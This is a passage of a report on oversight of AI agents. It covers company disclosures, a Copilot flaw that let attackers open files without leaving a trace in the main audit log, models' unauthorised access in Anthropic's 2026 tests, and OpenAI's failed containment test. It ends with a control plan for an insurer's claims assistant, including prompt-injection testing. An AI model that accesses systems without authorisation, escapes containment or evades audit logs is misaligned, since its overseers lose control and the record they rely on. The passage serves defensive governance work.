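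The largest gap was in published results. Fifteen of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index referred to a safety framework, but 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Some developers tested the underlying model but not the agent built on it. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with some information in all eight safety categories.

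These findings are good evidence about what companies disclose and weaker evidence about what they do. The researchers did not test any agents, so a documented stop button might not work, and a company that published nothing might have excellent controls. The Index also predates Copilot Cowork's release and the Australian addendum.

More recent evidence comes mostly from failures. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, which customers rely on to see who accessed what. Microsoft had captured the activity in a second logging system. Its investigators searched more than 90 million records there, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers had been harmed, and repaired the main log. Because the main log had failed without any sign of it, an organisation that keeps only one record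 of its agents' actions would have had no way to find out what had happened.

In the Australian addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency also recommends recording the model's written reasoning to help explain decisions. This record can help an engineer find a fault, but it is poor evidence of why an agent acted. Anthropic withdrew its first diagnosis of the unauthorised access during its 2026 tests because the diagnosis had relied too much on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

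The table sets out how far the evidence goes for each organisation.

| Organisation | Promised | Built | Shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Review of high-impact systems before release | Sensitive Use reviews, revocable identities, playbooks | One investigation that succeeded because of a second log; no figures for Cowork's defences |
| Anthropic | People keep control of agents | Settings to allow, ask or block; approval of whole plans | Low attack rates in some tests, mostly its own; its human testers missed most dangerous commands |
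| OpenAI | Confirmation before high-impact actions | Default approval for changes, watch mode, limits on apps | Fewer unauthorised transactions in its own tests; failed containment in July 2026 |
| Australian government | An accountable person, intervention, kill switches and rollback | Left to each agency | No test results in the addendum |
| Allianz | Human responsibility for claims | Seven agents and an employee's review; dashboards | Faster payments; no published error rates |

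OpenAI's failed containment happened in a research test without the protections of its public products, so it does not show that those products' confirmations fail. The Australian standard is too new to have a long record of results, so its entry is also less damning than it looks. Allianz and Microsoft have less excuse, because both run these systems every day and could publish the number of errors that people found.

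### A control record for the claims assistant

The insurer could fit its own answers on one page. The head of claims is responsible for the assistant. Any reviewer on duty can stop payments. Only the head of claims and the security lead together can restart them, after a trial of 20 payments with at most one error.

A stop switch has to freeze payments already in the queue as well as withdraw the assistant's permission to pay. If the insurer holds each payment for two hours, about 80 payments worth $24,000 are waiting at any time, and all of them would go out if the switch only withdrew permission.

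Some of the triggers depend on samples, so they will occasionally go off by chance. At the accepted error rate of 2 per cent, the insurer will find eight or more errors in a check of 200 payments, enough to set off the trigger, about one month in 20. This is tolerable because the insurer can investigate while payments wait. To test the reviewers, the insurer plants 60 wrong recommendations a month among others it knows are correct. If reviewers normally catch 60 per cent, they will catch 28 or fewer, which sets off the trigger, about one month in 40. If their catch rate fell to 40 per cent, this trigger would go off nearly nine months in ten.

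The test for prompt injection uses 300 bills with planted instructions, in a copy of the system that cannot send money. Even if none of the instructions works, similar attacks could still succeed up to 1 per cent of the time, so the payment limit stays in force whatever the result.

| Risk | Control | Owner | Test | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault causes many wrong payments | A separate program compares bills with payments; two-hour hold | Payments manager | Each month, feed in a batch with ten known errors | Six mismatches in a batch of 50: payments halt automatically |
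| Accuracy declines slowly | People work out 200 payments a month from the original documents | Claims quality manager | The monthly check itself | Eight or more wrong: halt payments and investigate |
| A planted instruction changes a payment | The model that reads bills has no tools; the account comes from the claimant's record | Security lead | 300 planted bills each quarter and after every model update | Any change of account, or a false total that passes the checks: halt payments |
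| The assistant exceeds its limit or pays twice | The payment system rejects sums above $500 and repeated payment labels | Payments manager | Each week, attempt a $501 payment and a duplicate | Either one succeeds: revoke the assistant's access |
| A wrong refusal or reduced payment | A reviewer decides, with the original documents on screen | Head of claims | 60 planted wrong recommendations a month, mixed with correct ones | 28 or fewer caught: hold refusals and reductions |
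| Reviewers have too little time | Separate queue for claims the assistant normally pays | Head of claims | Weekly count of files and working hours | Less than seven minutes a file on average: hold non-urgent refusals |
| The stop switch fails | The switch revokes access and freezes the queue | Payments manager | Each quarter, press it and watch for 15 minutes | Any payment after one minute: have the bank block the account |
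| The log is incomplete | Daily comparison of the log with the bank's records | Compliance officer | Each month, remove one entry from a test copy | Any payment missing from the log: halt payments |

The insurer should add the date and result of the latest test to each row. It should also name a deputy for every owner, because a fault may appear while the payments manager is on holiday. Most triggers stop only part of the work. If the reviewers' catch rate falls, for example, the insurer holds refusals until it finds the cause, but the assistant can keep paying valid claims.
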